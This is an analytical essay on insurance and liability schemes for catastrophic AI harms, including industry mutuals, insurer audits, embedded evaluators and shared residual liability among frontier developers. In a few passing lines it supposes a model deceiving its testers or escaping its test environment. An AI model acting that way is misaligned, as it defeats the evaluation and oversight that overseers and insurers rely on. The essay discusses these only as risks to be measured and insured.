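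The agreement also limits price competition. If an owner commits to moving by September 30, the new club can charge less than the old one as long as its rate isn't unreasonably low. After that date, it generally can't undercut the old club unless a committee finds the old rate unreasonably high. These rules make it harder for one club to attract the safest owners with slightly cheaper cover, which is what rivals do in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model. They also weaken competition that might benefit shipowners. John Trew, an adviser at the broker Marsh, defends the rules in Marsh's *The International Group* (2024), arguing that clubs sharing claims need to trust each other's management and that competing purely on price could leave some clubs unable to pay.

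### Afroze's pools for AI vendors and users

Afroze proposes that legislation establish AI Mutual Risk Pools, starting with financial services, healthcare and human resources. Members would include both the vendors of AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. Organisations above a certain size would have to join, for example those that use AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Victims would claim directly from the pool without having to prove fault.

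Compulsory membership would stop safer companies from leaving, but Afroze suggests that the pools might begin as voluntary and become compulsory over several years. They would then be most exposed to adverse selection when they were new and had the least money. (Afroze cites Siegelman on this danger, although Siegelman's article argues that people exaggerate it.)

Members with larger deployments would pay more, and those with good safety practices, such as regular bias audits and human oversight, would pay less. This resembles the nuclear industry's inspection-based pricing and makes sense while there is little claims history. But hiring and lending systems make so many decisions that these pools would probably soon see enough small claims to learn from, as the shipping clubs do. Afroze doesn't explicitly base contributions on members' claims. Doing so would help catch a company that passed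 its audits but kept harming people.

After compensating victims, a pool would recover the cost from any member whose negligence or rule-breaking caused the harm. A careless member would then pay for all the harm it caused, provided that the pool could prove negligence and the member had the money. This would do much more for safety than shared ownership alone. In the four-developer pool, sharing losses weakened the incentive to be safe, although Afroze suggests that mutuals avoid moral hazard because every member pays for a big loss.

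Recovery also takes away much of what members would be buying. Companies want liability insurance largely because their own staff might make a mistake, and under this plan a negligent member would eventually pay for its own mistakes. The shipping clubs are more generous. They are covering the *Dali* claim even though investigators concluded that the disaster was entirely preventable, as MarineLink's *Historic Settlement Finalized for Dali Allision with Francis Scott Key Bridge* reports. When a member's negligence caused harm, Afroze's pool would mainly pay victims quickly and then seek repayment from that member. That would help victims, and the other members would bear whatever the negligent company couldn't repay.

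For large claims, each sector's pool would pay the first $50 million, all the pools together would share the next $450 million, and joint reinsurance would cover losses above $500 million. The new pools would bear five times as much as the shipping clubs do before reinsurance begins, and they would not have the clubs' reserves. Sharing losses between sectors would also help less than it seems to, because most AI deployments depend on the same few model providers. A fault in one popular model could bring claims against banks, hospitals and employers in the same week.

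In a $20 billion disaster, the first two layers would pay $500 million, or 2.5 percent. Reinsurers would have to cover the other $19.5 billion, six times the reinsurance the shipping clubs buy for a single claim. Afroze cites the clubs' overspill agreement as a model but doesn't include a similar call on members for more money in the three layers for AI, so it is unclear who would pay if the reinsurance ran out.

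The plan is much better suited to covering losses from a biased hiring system than from a frontier developer's worst accident. A developer would join as a vendor to one of the covered sectors, but an attack on a power grid by a stolen model wouldn't fall under any of those sectors. Including deployers would add many more contributors, but a hospital or bank would know even less than a rival developer about the safety of a developer's next model.

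## The proposal for a mutual insurer owned by frontier AI developers

Afroze would put AI vendors in the same pools as the hospitals and banks that use their systems. Under another proposal, only the companies that build the most capable models would join, and they would insure each other against catastrophes. Cristian Trout, its main advocate, argued for it on his own in 2025 and then with Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). No such mutual exists, and by early December 2026 no developer appears to have announced one.

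All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which combines insurance for AI agents with safety standards and audits, according to VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents*. Such a company would have a lot to sell to a developers' mutual. Trout finished the 2025 research, which two nonprofits funded, before joining AIUC. AIUC also has links to Anthropic, a likely member of the mutual. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in AIUC, and Kvist used to work at Anthropic. Dattani sat on the board of METR, which assesses likely members, in September 2025, when the three published *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

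### What the mutual would do

Dattani and his co-authors begin with the weaknesses of lawsuits. Courts are slow and often lack the expertise to judge AI accidents. Most cases end in a settlement between lawyers, so no expert establishes what went wrong. A mutual insurer would put the developers' own money at stake. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool the cost of safety research.

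*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) proposes that the mutual be a nonprofit, that each member pay according to its risk and how much it deploys, and that no single member control the board. Under the plan in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers would pay first, then the mutual, and then the government for losses too large for anyone else. The mutual would draw on the expertise of ordinary insurers and reinsurers, as NEIL does, but most of the money would have to come from elsewhere. That report has 37 authors, including employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, but authorship didn't commit them or their employers to its recommendations.

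Suppose thieves steal a model from one of the four developers and use it in a cyberattack, and the developer owes hospitals $20 billion. Ordinary insurers might pay the first $300 million, about as much cover as OpenAI had in 2025. The mutual would pay the other $19.7 billion from its reserves and, presumably, from extra payments by its members. Engineers from the other developers would work out how the thieves got in. The mutual would turn their findings into a security requirement for all members and charge the careless developer more the next year.

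### When insurance makes a company more careful

Trout's 2025 paper examines when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. It begins with an ideal company that spends on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Buying insurance weakens that company's incentive to take care. The insurer can respond with retentions, inspections, lower premiums for safer customers and refusals to pay, but at best these restore the company's original level of care.

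If the company was already careless for reasons other than insurance, the insurer's efforts can reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. A useful test is the earlier example of a safety programme that costs $250 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion loss from 3 to 1 percent.

| | Developer with $40 billion | Developer with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $400 million | $100 million |
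| Full cover at a fixed price | nothing | nothing |
| Full cover, with a lower price for a verified programme | $400 million | $400 million |

*What each developer saves in a year by running the programme.*

The richer developer would have bought the programme without insurance, so even a very good insurer can't improve on its decision. The poorer one buys it only when an insurer checks the programme and lowers the premium from $600 million to $200 million. But the poorer developer wouldn't choose to be insured, because the programme and the premium together cost $450 million a year, three times the $150 million it expects to lose without cover. This is why Trout's argument leads towards compulsory insurance.

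Trout gives five reasons to think that AI developers take too little care:

- they are racing for a market that may soon be worth trillions of dollars;
- rivals benefit from a company's safety research without paying for it;
- one bad accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, but each company would rather leave the cost of preventing it to the others;
- a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company responsible;
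- young companies tend to neglect rare dangers, and the one most willing to race ahead has probably underestimated them the most.

These reasons vary in strength. For the richest developers, bankruptcy matters only in disasters much larger than $20 billion. Insurance also does little about the race unless the insurer can delay a release, because a premium of a few hundred million dollars is small compared with the possible prize. Insurance is more promising for the problems of shared research and shared reputation, because an insurer that covered every developer would have a direct interest in solving them.

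### One insurer for the whole industry

A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours, but usually ignores that benefit when deciding whether to pay for the work. Trout points out that an insurer covering the whole neighbourhood would take it into account. Likewise, a mutual covering the AI developers would consider the benefit to all of them when deciding whether to fund safety research that any developer can use.

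Suppose a research project costs $300 million a year and lowers each of the four developers' risk by half a percentage point, saving each of them $100 million a year in expected losses. No developer would fund it alone. If two competing insurers each covered two developers in full, each insurer would save $200 million, and neither would fund it. A single insurer covering all four would save $400 million and would fund it.

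Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. A monopoly owned by shareholders could fund the same research, but it could also overcharge developers, who would have no other insurer. A mutual would return any surplus to the developers. Trout's own case for mutuals is mostly historical. He thinks they have the best record of combining effective oversight with lasting financial protection, because they coordinate their members, pay for things that benefit everyone and use peer pressure.

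The history of mutuals is less consistent than this suggests. American nuclear plants became much safer, but it is hard to separate the effect of their mutual from that of the regulator. The German miners' mutuals struggled to stop members from feigning illness. Owning the insurer gives members a reason to watch each other, but it doesn't guarantee that they will agree on what to do.

If the four developers voted on whether to make the safety programme compulsory, the vote would be tied. All four split losses equally, and the two safer developers already meet the standard. If both riskier developers adopted the programme, every member's expected payment would fall from $400 million to $200 million a year. Each safer member would gain $200 million and vote in favour. Each riskier member would also save $200 million but would spend $250 million on the programme, so it would lose $50 million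 and vote against.

If contributions were fair, a riskier member would save $400 million by adopting the programme and would have no reason to oppose it. The mutual therefore needs reasonably accurate prices before it can expect its members to vote for strict standards. Without them, it would need independent directors who could outvote the members with the most to lose.

### A narrow mandate with high limits

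Trout argues in a 2025 paper that developers probably won't form such an insurer without government intervention. Trout compares two kinds of insurance mandate, one "broad, shallow and permissive" and the other "narrow, deep and restrictive", and prefers the second.

The mandate would apply only to a few major developers, and only to catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Trout finds that insurance does less to improve safety when accidents are small or hurt a company's own customers. A company whose chatbot gives bad advice can lose business, so it already has a reason to fix the chatbot. But victims of an attack with a stolen model may never have been the developer's customers, in which case they can't punish it by buying from someone else.

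The depth of coverage matters because an insurer with little at stake has little reason to investigate. In the four-developer example, the safety programme would save an insurer with a $50 million policy an average of only $1 million a year, so it wouldn't be worth sending inspectors who cost more than that. An insurer covering the whole $20 billion would save an average of $400 million a year.

Trout would also bar developers from insuring themselves through captives. Google and Microsoft already have captives, and he expects the largest developers to use them if ordinary insurers exclude AI catastrophes. A developer with a captive could comply with the mandate by moving money between its own accounts, without any independent check on its safety. The bar also guards against adverse selection, because the richest developers gain least from pooling and would find it easiest to leave.

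As Trout acknowledges, high limits also increase moral hazard. A developer with enough money could keep a retention of $10 billion, which was just enough to make the safety programme worth buying in the equal-sharing pool. But the developer would then bear half of a $20 billion loss itself.

A narrow mandate would also leave the mutual with very few claims to learn from. Shipping clubs can tell careful owners from careless ones because small claims are common. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would instead require developers to buy private liability insurance, have an industry pool absorb recurring losses below the level of a catastrophe, and have the federal government reinsure the rarest disasters. Stetler's pool would collect useful records much faster than Trout's, but it would deal mostly with accidents that, if Trout is right, developers already have fairly good reasons to prevent.

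### Whether insurers would reward safety

Drawing on lessons from cyber insurance, a 2025 paper by Daniel Schwarcz, a scholar of insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity, doubts that liability insurers would price AI cover in a way that made developers safer. Trout presents his proposal partly as a response to them, and he concedes much of their argument.

Trout agrees that AI changes so quickly that insurers may know much less than developers do, and that past losses may be a poor guide to future ones. Cyber insurers had the same problem when they relied on long annual questionnaires. They now scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. Trout expects AI insurers to use similar methods, but it is easier to design a scan for known weaknesses in a company's network than one for a model that might deceive its testers.

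His second answer is that crude prices still help. An insurer that can't judge a developer's safety work can still charge more for wider deployment, which discourages excessive activity. But if all four developers deploy equally widely, each would pay $400 million a year, the same price that drove the safer ones away. The premium would also do little to discourage activity, since over ten years it would total $4 billion, or half a percent of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power.

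The hardest part of the objection is that liability insurers can save money without preventing harm. They pay when a customer is legally responsible for harm, so making responsibility harder to prove also reduces their losses. Trout describes cases in which cyber insurers supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because the findings might have been evidence of negligence. This made the customer less likely to learn how to prevent the next attack.

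A developers' mutual would face the same temptation, and peer reviews could make it worse. A frank account of how thieves stole a model would help the other members protect theirs, but victims' lawyers would want to see it too. If it helped the victims win, all the members would have to pay.

Trout's remedy is no-fault liability for certain catastrophes. A developer would owe damages whether or not it had been careless, so hiding evidence of negligence would gain it little. He points to workplace injuries, which fell by 50 percent between 1926 and 1945, after American laws had made employers clearly liable and insurers had sent in safety engineers. Machinery and working practices were also changing for other reasons, so insurance doesn't explain the whole decline. Trout and colleagues also ask governments to change the rules on what evidence plaintiffs can obtain in lawsuits, so that companies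 don't hide or destroy records of incidents.

Insurers' behaviour in 2026 mostly supports Schwarcz and Wolff. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to reduce it. These exclusions are also a fair argument for a mutual, which would exist to cover the risks that ordinary insurers refuse, but they don't show that a mutual would price those risks well.

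### What tests can reveal

AI is easier to test than nuclear power because testers can repeatedly and fairly cheaply try to make a live system fail. Some insurers already run simulations before selling AI policies, and Hindustan Times calls the result a de facto audit. Trout and colleagues recommend combining such tests with audits of the organisation, data on how customers use its systems and technical investigations after incidents. They expect these methods to be tested in the market for ordinary AI insurance before anyone relies on them for catastrophes.

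No test can measure a developer's catastrophic risk directly. Suppose a model performs a billion tasks a year, and each has the same tiny chance of causing the $20 billion loss. A 1 percent yearly risk means one disaster per 100 billion tasks, and a 3 percent risk means three. Testers would need hundreds of billions of realistic trials to distinguish the two. Instead, they have to look for warning signs, such as safeguards that attackers can get around, and judge how likely these are to lead to a disaster.

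That judgement doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose half of all developers are riskier and an audit grades each one as safer or riskier, with the same accuracy for both. If the audit is right 81 percent of the time, the fair price for a developer graded safer is $276 million a year, which is the most that a safer developer with $40 billion and logarithmic utility will pay. If the audit were less accurate, even correctly graded safer developers would leave. Even at 81 percent accuracy, about one in five safer developers would be graded riskier and charged $524 million a year, and would leave if the law allowed.

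Nobody knows whether today's audits are that accurate. Catastrophes are rare, so a grader of catastrophic risk could be wrong for decades without anyone noticing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that governments could help by giving insurers summary scores that private evaluators can't produce, drawn from classified tests of whether models assist with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

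It also matters who pays the assessor. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes relying on verifiers who have no money at stake and favors mandatory liability insurance instead. Its model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate vehicles. The insurers want accurate ratings because they pay for the crashes. In a mutual, the developers would again be paying their own assessor, but each would also pay for the others' accidents. Each member would therefore want lenient treatment for itself and strict treatment for its rivals. That is better than an arrangement where every customer just wants a good grade, but the members might all agree to be lenient with each other.

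### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two likely members gave outsiders much closer access than before. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. It compared these staff to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

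OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Zvi calls them "somewhat embedded evaluators" in *AI #195*, which seems fair given those limits.

These assessors would be more useful to a mutual than their published reports, which can leave out evidence like the examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. An assessor could read everything and send the mutual only a grade, so the mutual wouldn't need to see the evidence itself.

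METR is especially well placed to do this because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and could compare them by the same standard. Even a judgement of their relative risks would be valuable, since that is enough to set fair shares.

The present agreements don't appear to serve this purpose, and using them for it could change how they work. In the example, the two fair prices differ by $400 million a year. A developer with that much money depending on its grade would have good reason to narrow the assessor's scope, delay its access or argue over every finding. It might still be frank about a problem it had already fixed, but revealing an unfixed one would be expensive. Nuclear operators face a similar temptation, but unlike AI developers, who admitted their assessors by choice, they can't easily refuse INPO's inspectors without endangering their property insurance.

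A mutual could reduce the temptation by making access a condition of cover and charging members more for concealing a problem than for having one. It would also need rules on conflicts of interest. For example, if AIUC provided services to the mutual, Dattani could not comfortably have a role at METR while METR graded the members.

### Rivals on the board

Directors from competing developers wouldn't need to see each other's files. The mutual's own staff could receive the assessors' grades and set premiums, while the board would only approve the method. INPO, also an industry body, keeps its detailed reports confidential and still tells senior executives who is doing badly.

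Secrets would be harder to keep with so few members. INPO can remove a plant's name before sharing a lesson with the operators of 95 reactors. In a mutual of four developers, the other three could often guess whose incident it was from the kind of model involved. Members could also learn about each other from their premiums. A safer developer that paid $200 million out of a known total of $1.6 billion could infer that two of the other three were riskier, and might well know enough to guess which two.

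Incident reviews are the most sensitive part of the proposal. To explain how a model escaped its test environment, a developer might have to describe an unreleased model and its training, which competitors could use, and the weaknesses of its monitoring, which attackers could use. An independent team could investigate and circulate only the remedy, but the members' own experts would then learn less from the failure.

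Competitors can own a mutual together. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that many of the largest American law firms do, although they compete for the same work. Law firms also guard valuable secrets, but a claim against one is unlikely to show its rivals how to build a profitable product, as a claim against an AI developer might.

### Four members and a $20 billion bill

Trout admits that pooling does not spread rare, enormous losses very well. His case for the mutual rests more on prevention, since an insurer that could lose billions has a strong reason to study the danger and enforce safeguards. The mutual would still have to cover the losses if prevention failed.

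If the four developers paid only their fair contributions, the mutual would collect $1.6 billion a year and take twelve and a half years to save $20 billion. The chance of no accident in that time is only about 36 percent. The members could instead put in $5 billion each at the start. If keeping that money in safe assets cost them 2 percent a year in lost returns, each would lose $100 million a year. That is more than the $88 million a year that a safer member gained from pooling with fair contributions and a risk tolerance of $20 billion.

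Having members promise to pay after an accident costs less than holding reserves in advance. NEIL, the nuclear utilities' mutual insurer, can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium in this way. The same rule would let the developers' mutual raise $16 billion after an accident, or $17.6 billion including that year's premiums, which is still $2.4 billion short of the $20 billion it would need.

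Promises also depend on the members' ability to pay after a disaster. One of Trout's arguments for the mutual is that members would have a reason to police each other, because a disaster at one company would hurt the reputation of all of them, as Three Mile Island did to the nuclear industry. If so, members would also be less able to cover each other's losses, because their share prices would fall just as the mutual asked them for billions, and customers and lenders might be leaving as well.

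*Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore treats the mutual as one layer among several. It suggests selling some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds and having the government cover the largest losses. The report expects private insurance to withstand catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, which looks optimistic given that OpenAI had a few hundred million dollars of cover. It says that even limits in the billions for businesses using AI agents would take until 2030 to achieve and would require much more cooperation between insurers.

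### Antitrust law and the charge of a cartel

A mutual would bring competitors together to set prices for cover, agree on safety requirements and perhaps punish companies that ignored them. In other industries, agreements among rivals on prices or output are often illegal. Trout responds by pointing to the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a 1945 law that shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law. The government could also signal that it wouldn't challenge the mutual.

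The antitrust protection applies to the business of insurance, so it would probably cover the setting of premiums more securely than it would cover an agreement among members to delay their next models. As a US federal law, it also wouldn't bind the European Commission, which cleared the shipping clubs' agreements in 1999 only after the clubs had amended them.

The Act doesn't protect boycotts either, so Trout infers that the mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude an AI company. This affects safety too, because expulsion is one of the few penalties a rich developer might fear. The mutual could still expel a member for failing a clear standard that applied to everyone. But if the law required cover and only the mutual sold it, expulsion could shut the company down, so its rivals shouldn't make that decision alone.

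The developers' cooperation on safety has already drawn accusations of this kind. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that in September 2026 the three companies were discussing a self-regulatory organisation. They took the idea from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted a mostly industry-funded body to test the most powerful models before release. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as accepting that AI needs guardrails but objecting to who writes them.

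Gomez's objection applies at least as well to a mutual, though he wasn't discussing one. The largest developers could write requirements that suited their own methods and cost smaller rivals far more in proportion to their revenue. They could also charge newcomers high premiums on the grounds that nobody knew their risk. It would be hard to tell an unfair premium from a cautious one, because the probability of a catastrophe is unknown.

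There is also a reasonable case for a mutual. Without one, Trout expects large companies to insure themselves and smaller ones to go without cover or pay very high prices. A mutual that had to admit any developer meeting its standards could help the smaller ones. Its members would also have a financial incentive that a standards body lacks, since they would lose money if its tests missed a dangerous model. Independent directors, published admission rules and a right of appeal to a regulator would make abuse less likely, though the regulator would need much of the mutual's expertise to judge appeals.

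### If the developers won't form one

In an essay of January 2026, Trout proposes first encouraging developers to form a mutual. If none appeared, the government could require developers to carry catastrophe cover and more or less force insurers to provide it through a *joint-underwriting company*, a dedicated pool of insurers that sells cover unavailable elsewhere. His example is American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer of liability cover for nuclear plants. Trout expects developers to pay more under this arrangement and to have a more hostile relationship with their insurer. He thinks the threat of it might persuade them to form a mutual.

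The compulsory version would avoid several of the mutual's problems. Developers wouldn't sit on the board, so they wouldn't set terms for their competitors or read about each other's failures. Insurers with many other kinds of business would bear the losses, and a disaster at one developer wouldn't weaken all of these insurers the way it would weaken the other developers. But these insurers would know less about AI than the developers' own engineers, and a developer would have even less reason to be open with them.

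Such a company might also have little capacity. American Nuclear Insurers offers $500 million per site after almost seventy years in business, and a similar amount would cover 2.5 percent of a $20 billion loss. Legislators could order insurers to provide more, but forcing them to take on a risk they can't price could leave them unable to pay other policyholders' claims.

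## The proposal to make developers pay for each other's unpaid damages

A law could make developers pay for each other's unpaid damages instead of forcing insurers to sell cover. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest, each in proportion to how risky it is.

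Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a compulsory pool to cover the part of a loss that the responsible developer can't pay. Safer developers couldn't leave it, and victims would recover more than one company's assets. Friedman also hopes that the pool would make rivals cooperate. Since each might have to pay for the others' disasters, they might agree on safety standards, share tools for controlling AI systems or set up a mutual of the kind Trout wants. His law would leave those choices to the developers, because he thinks they understand the technology better than regulators and can act faster.

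The proposed law would not determine who is liable in the first place. Friedman concedes that if courts rarely held developers liable, other developers would face little risk of having to pay for them, and the scheme would have little effect.

### Dividing a $35 billion shortfall

Suppose a court orders a developer to pay $60 billion, but it has only $25 billion. Three other developers have risk scores of 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7. A developer with score s pays

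$35 billion × s/7,

so the three owe $5 billion, $10 billion and $20 billion. If the last of them could pay only $12 billion, the law would have to say whether the other two owed the missing $8 billion or the victims went without it.

The scores matter more than they would in an ordinary pool because the developer that caused the accident pays no share of the shortfall. If the loss in the four-developer example were tripled to $60 billion, the developer that caused it could pay $40 billion, leaving $20 billion unpaid. If the other three split that shortfall equally, a safer developer would pay an average of $467 million a year and a riskier one only $333 million (ignoring years with two accidents). The riskier developers would pay less because they cause most of the accidents and never contribute to their own shortfalls. With scores of 1 for the safer developers and 3 for the riskier ones,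 the averages become $269 million and $531 million, much closer to the fair contributions of $200 million and $600 million.

### Failed insurers and insured banks

Friedman's main model is the state guaranty fund, which pays customers' claims when an insurance company fails. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of state insurance regulators, publishes a template for the laws that create these funds, the *Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Association Model Act* (2009). It requires insurers to belong to the fund to keep their licences. After a failure, the surviving insurers pay the claims, up to $500,000 per claimant for most types of policy. An insurer may defer its share if paying would take it below the minimum capital for its licence, but it can't pay dividends in the meantime.

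The surviving insurers' shares depend on how much insurance they sold the year before. A reckless insurer pays no more than a prudent one of the same size, so the funds are a model for when other developers should pay, but not for how to charge them by risk. The template also limits each insurer's yearly payment to 2 percent of its premiums. If a similar limit applied to the three developers' revenues, and those were $25 billion, $50 billion and $100 billion a year, they would pay a total of $3.5 billion a year, and victims would wait ten years for the full $35 billion.

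The funds are also poor evidence that shared liability makes competitors watch each other, because insurers can get much of the money back. NAIC's *Guaranty Associations and Funds* lists higher premiums, surcharges and tax offsets as ways property and casualty insurers may recover their payments. NAIC's *Property and Casualty Guaranty Association Laws* (2024) shows that some states let an insurer deduct a fifth of its payment from its tax bill each year for five years, which returns all of it except the interest. An insurer has little reason to worry about a rival's failure if taxpayers will eventually cover its share.

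Friedman's model for charging by risk is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures bank deposits. The FDIC charges each bank a rate that depends on the bank's risk, applied to a base that grows with the bank's size. Under the rates in force until 2011, it sorted banks into four risk categories every quarter, mainly by their capital and their examiners' judgement. The safest banks paid 12 cents per $100 and the riskiest paid 45 cents.

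The FDIC's *Assessments* (2016) replaced these categories for established small banks with a statistical estimate of the chance that a bank will fail within three years. The agency had plenty of data for this estimate because hundreds of banks had failed. The examiners' rating of a bank still sets a minimum or maximum for its rate. AI developers have no history of catastrophes from which to make such an estimate, and no government examiners to rate them.

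### A formula that measures size

Friedman suggests estimating a developer's riskiness from its computing power, its revenue from AI products and the number of parameters in its models (the values that training adjusts), though *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* mentions only computing power and revenue. An auditor could check all three from technical records and accounts, so the scheme wouldn't depend on honest reports about safety, which is an advantage over the pools that ask members for their own probabilities.

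But all three inputs measure scale. They resemble the FDIC's base and leave out the rate, which distinguishes a careful bank from a careless one. In the table below, the three developers that must cover the $35 billion differ in care as well as size.

| | Small and careless | Medium | Large and careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score based on scale | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Yearly chance of a $60 billion accident | 3% | 2% | 1% |
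| Most it could pay | $10 billion | $25 billion | $100 billion |
| Share based on scale | $5 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Share based on scale × chance | $9.5 billion | $12.7 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Share based on expected unpaid damages | $23.9 billion | $11.1 billion | nothing |

Under the scale formula, the large developer pays four times as much as the small one, even though it is a third as likely to have an accident. It could also pay its own $60 billion judgment in full, so the others would never have to cover its damages. Revenue is an especially awkward measure because a developer that earns more can usually pay more of its own damages.

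There are two reasons not to dismiss the formula. First, a larger developer's accidents may do more damage because more people use its models, a possibility the table leaves out. Second, only the large developer could comfortably pay $20 billion, and the small developer couldn't pay the $23.9 billion it would owe in the last row. Revenue may therefore be a better measure of a developer's ability to pay than of the danger it poses.

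The formula does much less to encourage care. Friedman expects developers to become safer to reduce their shares, but the $250 million safety programme from the earlier examples wouldn't change a developer's computing power, parameters or revenue. The large developer would still owe $20 billion after adopting the programme. It could reduce its share to $14 billion by halving its scale, but that would be useful only if scale were the main source of danger.

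Friedman himself gives a reason to doubt that. His example of regulation falling behind is a rule that applies only above a certain parameter count and so misses new designs that become dangerous at smaller sizes. A formula that set shares by parameter count would have the same weakness. Even banking rules need their thresholds updated regularly. The FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026) would raise the line between small and large banks from $10 billion to $30 billion in assets and then adjust it every four years, which is a very long time in AI.

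A charge based on scale also resembles the fixed tax per barrel that funds America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. Trout argues that such national compensation funds create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance and are reasonable only alongside strict regulation. Friedman's scheme can avoid much of this moral hazard by making the responsible developer pay everything it can before the others pay anything.

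### When the others start to pay

Other developers would pay only once the responsible developer can no longer pay. Friedman calls this an exhaustion threshold and thinks it is probably the cleanest way to limit moral hazard. It works like a very large retention, and guaranty funds similarly pay only after an insurer becomes insolvent.

He worries that requiring exhaustion would force the developer to fail. A failing developer might have been close to a major safety breakthrough, or be the company best able to prevent further harm. Its staff and technology might also go to a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor. He therefore considers other thresholds, such as a fixed sum, a percentage of what the developer can pay, or a decision by a government authority. The law could also require exhaustion in most cases and allow exceptions.

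The table compares these options for the developer with $25 billion, assuming the safety programme would cut the yearly chance of a $60 billion accident from 3 percent to 1 percent.

| The others start to pay after | Developer pays | Others pay | Programme saves the developer | Programme saves the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has paid all it can | $25 billion | $35 billion | $500 million a year | $700 million a year |
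| It has paid half of what it can | $12.5 billion | $47.5 billion | $250 million a year | $950 million a year |
| It has paid $10 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion | $200 million a year | $1 billion a year |
| An authority decides (a 50% chance of relief after $10 billion) | $17.5 billion on average | $42.5 billion on average | $350 million a year | $850 million a year |

If the developer must exhaust its own assets before the others pay, it buys the $250 million programme. With a fixed threshold of $10 billion it doesn't, and with the percentage threshold it only breaks even. A fixed threshold weakens the incentives of rich developers most. A developer with $100 billion would save $1.2 billion a year from the programme if it had to pay for the whole accident, but only $200 million with the $10 billion threshold.

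An authority with discretion could save a developer that was worth saving, but developers would try to guess its decision. The most capable developer would have the best claim to be indispensable, and so the most reason to expect help. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for a similar problem, in which a company expects the government to rescue it.

Friedman's most promising remedy is to treat the others' payments as loans. If the developer in the third row eventually repaid all $50 billion, it would bear the full cost of its accident, and the programme would be worth more to it than under exhaustion. Keeping a developer in business might therefore make it pay more in the end. Until then, though, it would have $15 billion in assets and $50 billion in debt. A second accident would cost it very little that it didn't already owe, so somebody would have to supervise it closely. Friedman also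 suggests cutting off government grants and legal safe harbours for developers that trigger the scheme.

### Whether rivals could keep watch

Friedman argues that any remaining moral hazard could be useful, because developers that thought a rival had become reckless would have more reason to put pressure on it. He also points out that judgment-proof developers already take risks at other people's expense, and that his scheme would shift the cost from the public to the AI industry.

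He is right about the incentive. If the threshold were lowered from exhaustion to $10 billion, the programme would save the others $1 billion a year instead of $700 million, but it would save the developer itself $300 million less. The total saving is $1.2 billion a year in every row of the table, and the threshold only determines how it is divided. A lower threshold therefore moves part of the incentive from the company that controls the systems to companies that can't see inside them.

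Unequal shares help with one problem, which is that no member of the four-developer pool would pay for a proper inspection on its own. Here, with scores of 1, 2 and 4 and a $10 billion threshold, the programme would save the largest rival $571 million a year. That rival could profitably pay for the whole programme, and a subsidy of slightly more than $50 million would be enough to persuade the developer to buy it.

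But the rival would first have to know that the developer lacked the programme, and later that it was running a real one. A rival relying on public information would have learned of Anthropic's January 2026 break-in eight months late. An independent assessor such as METR could inspect the developer on its rivals' behalf, but a careless developer might refuse. A mutual can respond to a refusal by withdrawing cover, whereas under Friedman's law the rivals would have to pay whether or not the developer had allowed an inspection. They would have a strong reason to monitor the developer but no obvious way to make it cooperate, unless the law also gave them a right to audit.

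Shared liability would also give developers a reason to withhold evidence of a competitor's negligence. At present, a developer that finds such evidence pays nothing if victims use it in court. Under shared liability, helping the victims win in the $60 billion case could cost the developer as much as $20 billion. No-fault liability would reduce this incentive.

The scheme is also unlikely to slow the race between developers, as Friedman hopes it will. In Tan's model of a race, liability makes a developer wait only if causing an accident costs it more than a rival's accident would. Suppose the developer with a score of 4 also has only $25 billion. Without the scheme, causing the accident costs it $25 billion and a rival's accident costs it nothing. With the scheme, a rival's accident costs it $20 billion, so the difference shrinks to $5 billion. At a 3 percent chance of disaster, this reduces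 the expected penalty for going first from $750 million to $150 million, a small change that weakens the incentive to wait. Friedman's hope therefore depends on the developers reaching enforceable safety agreements.

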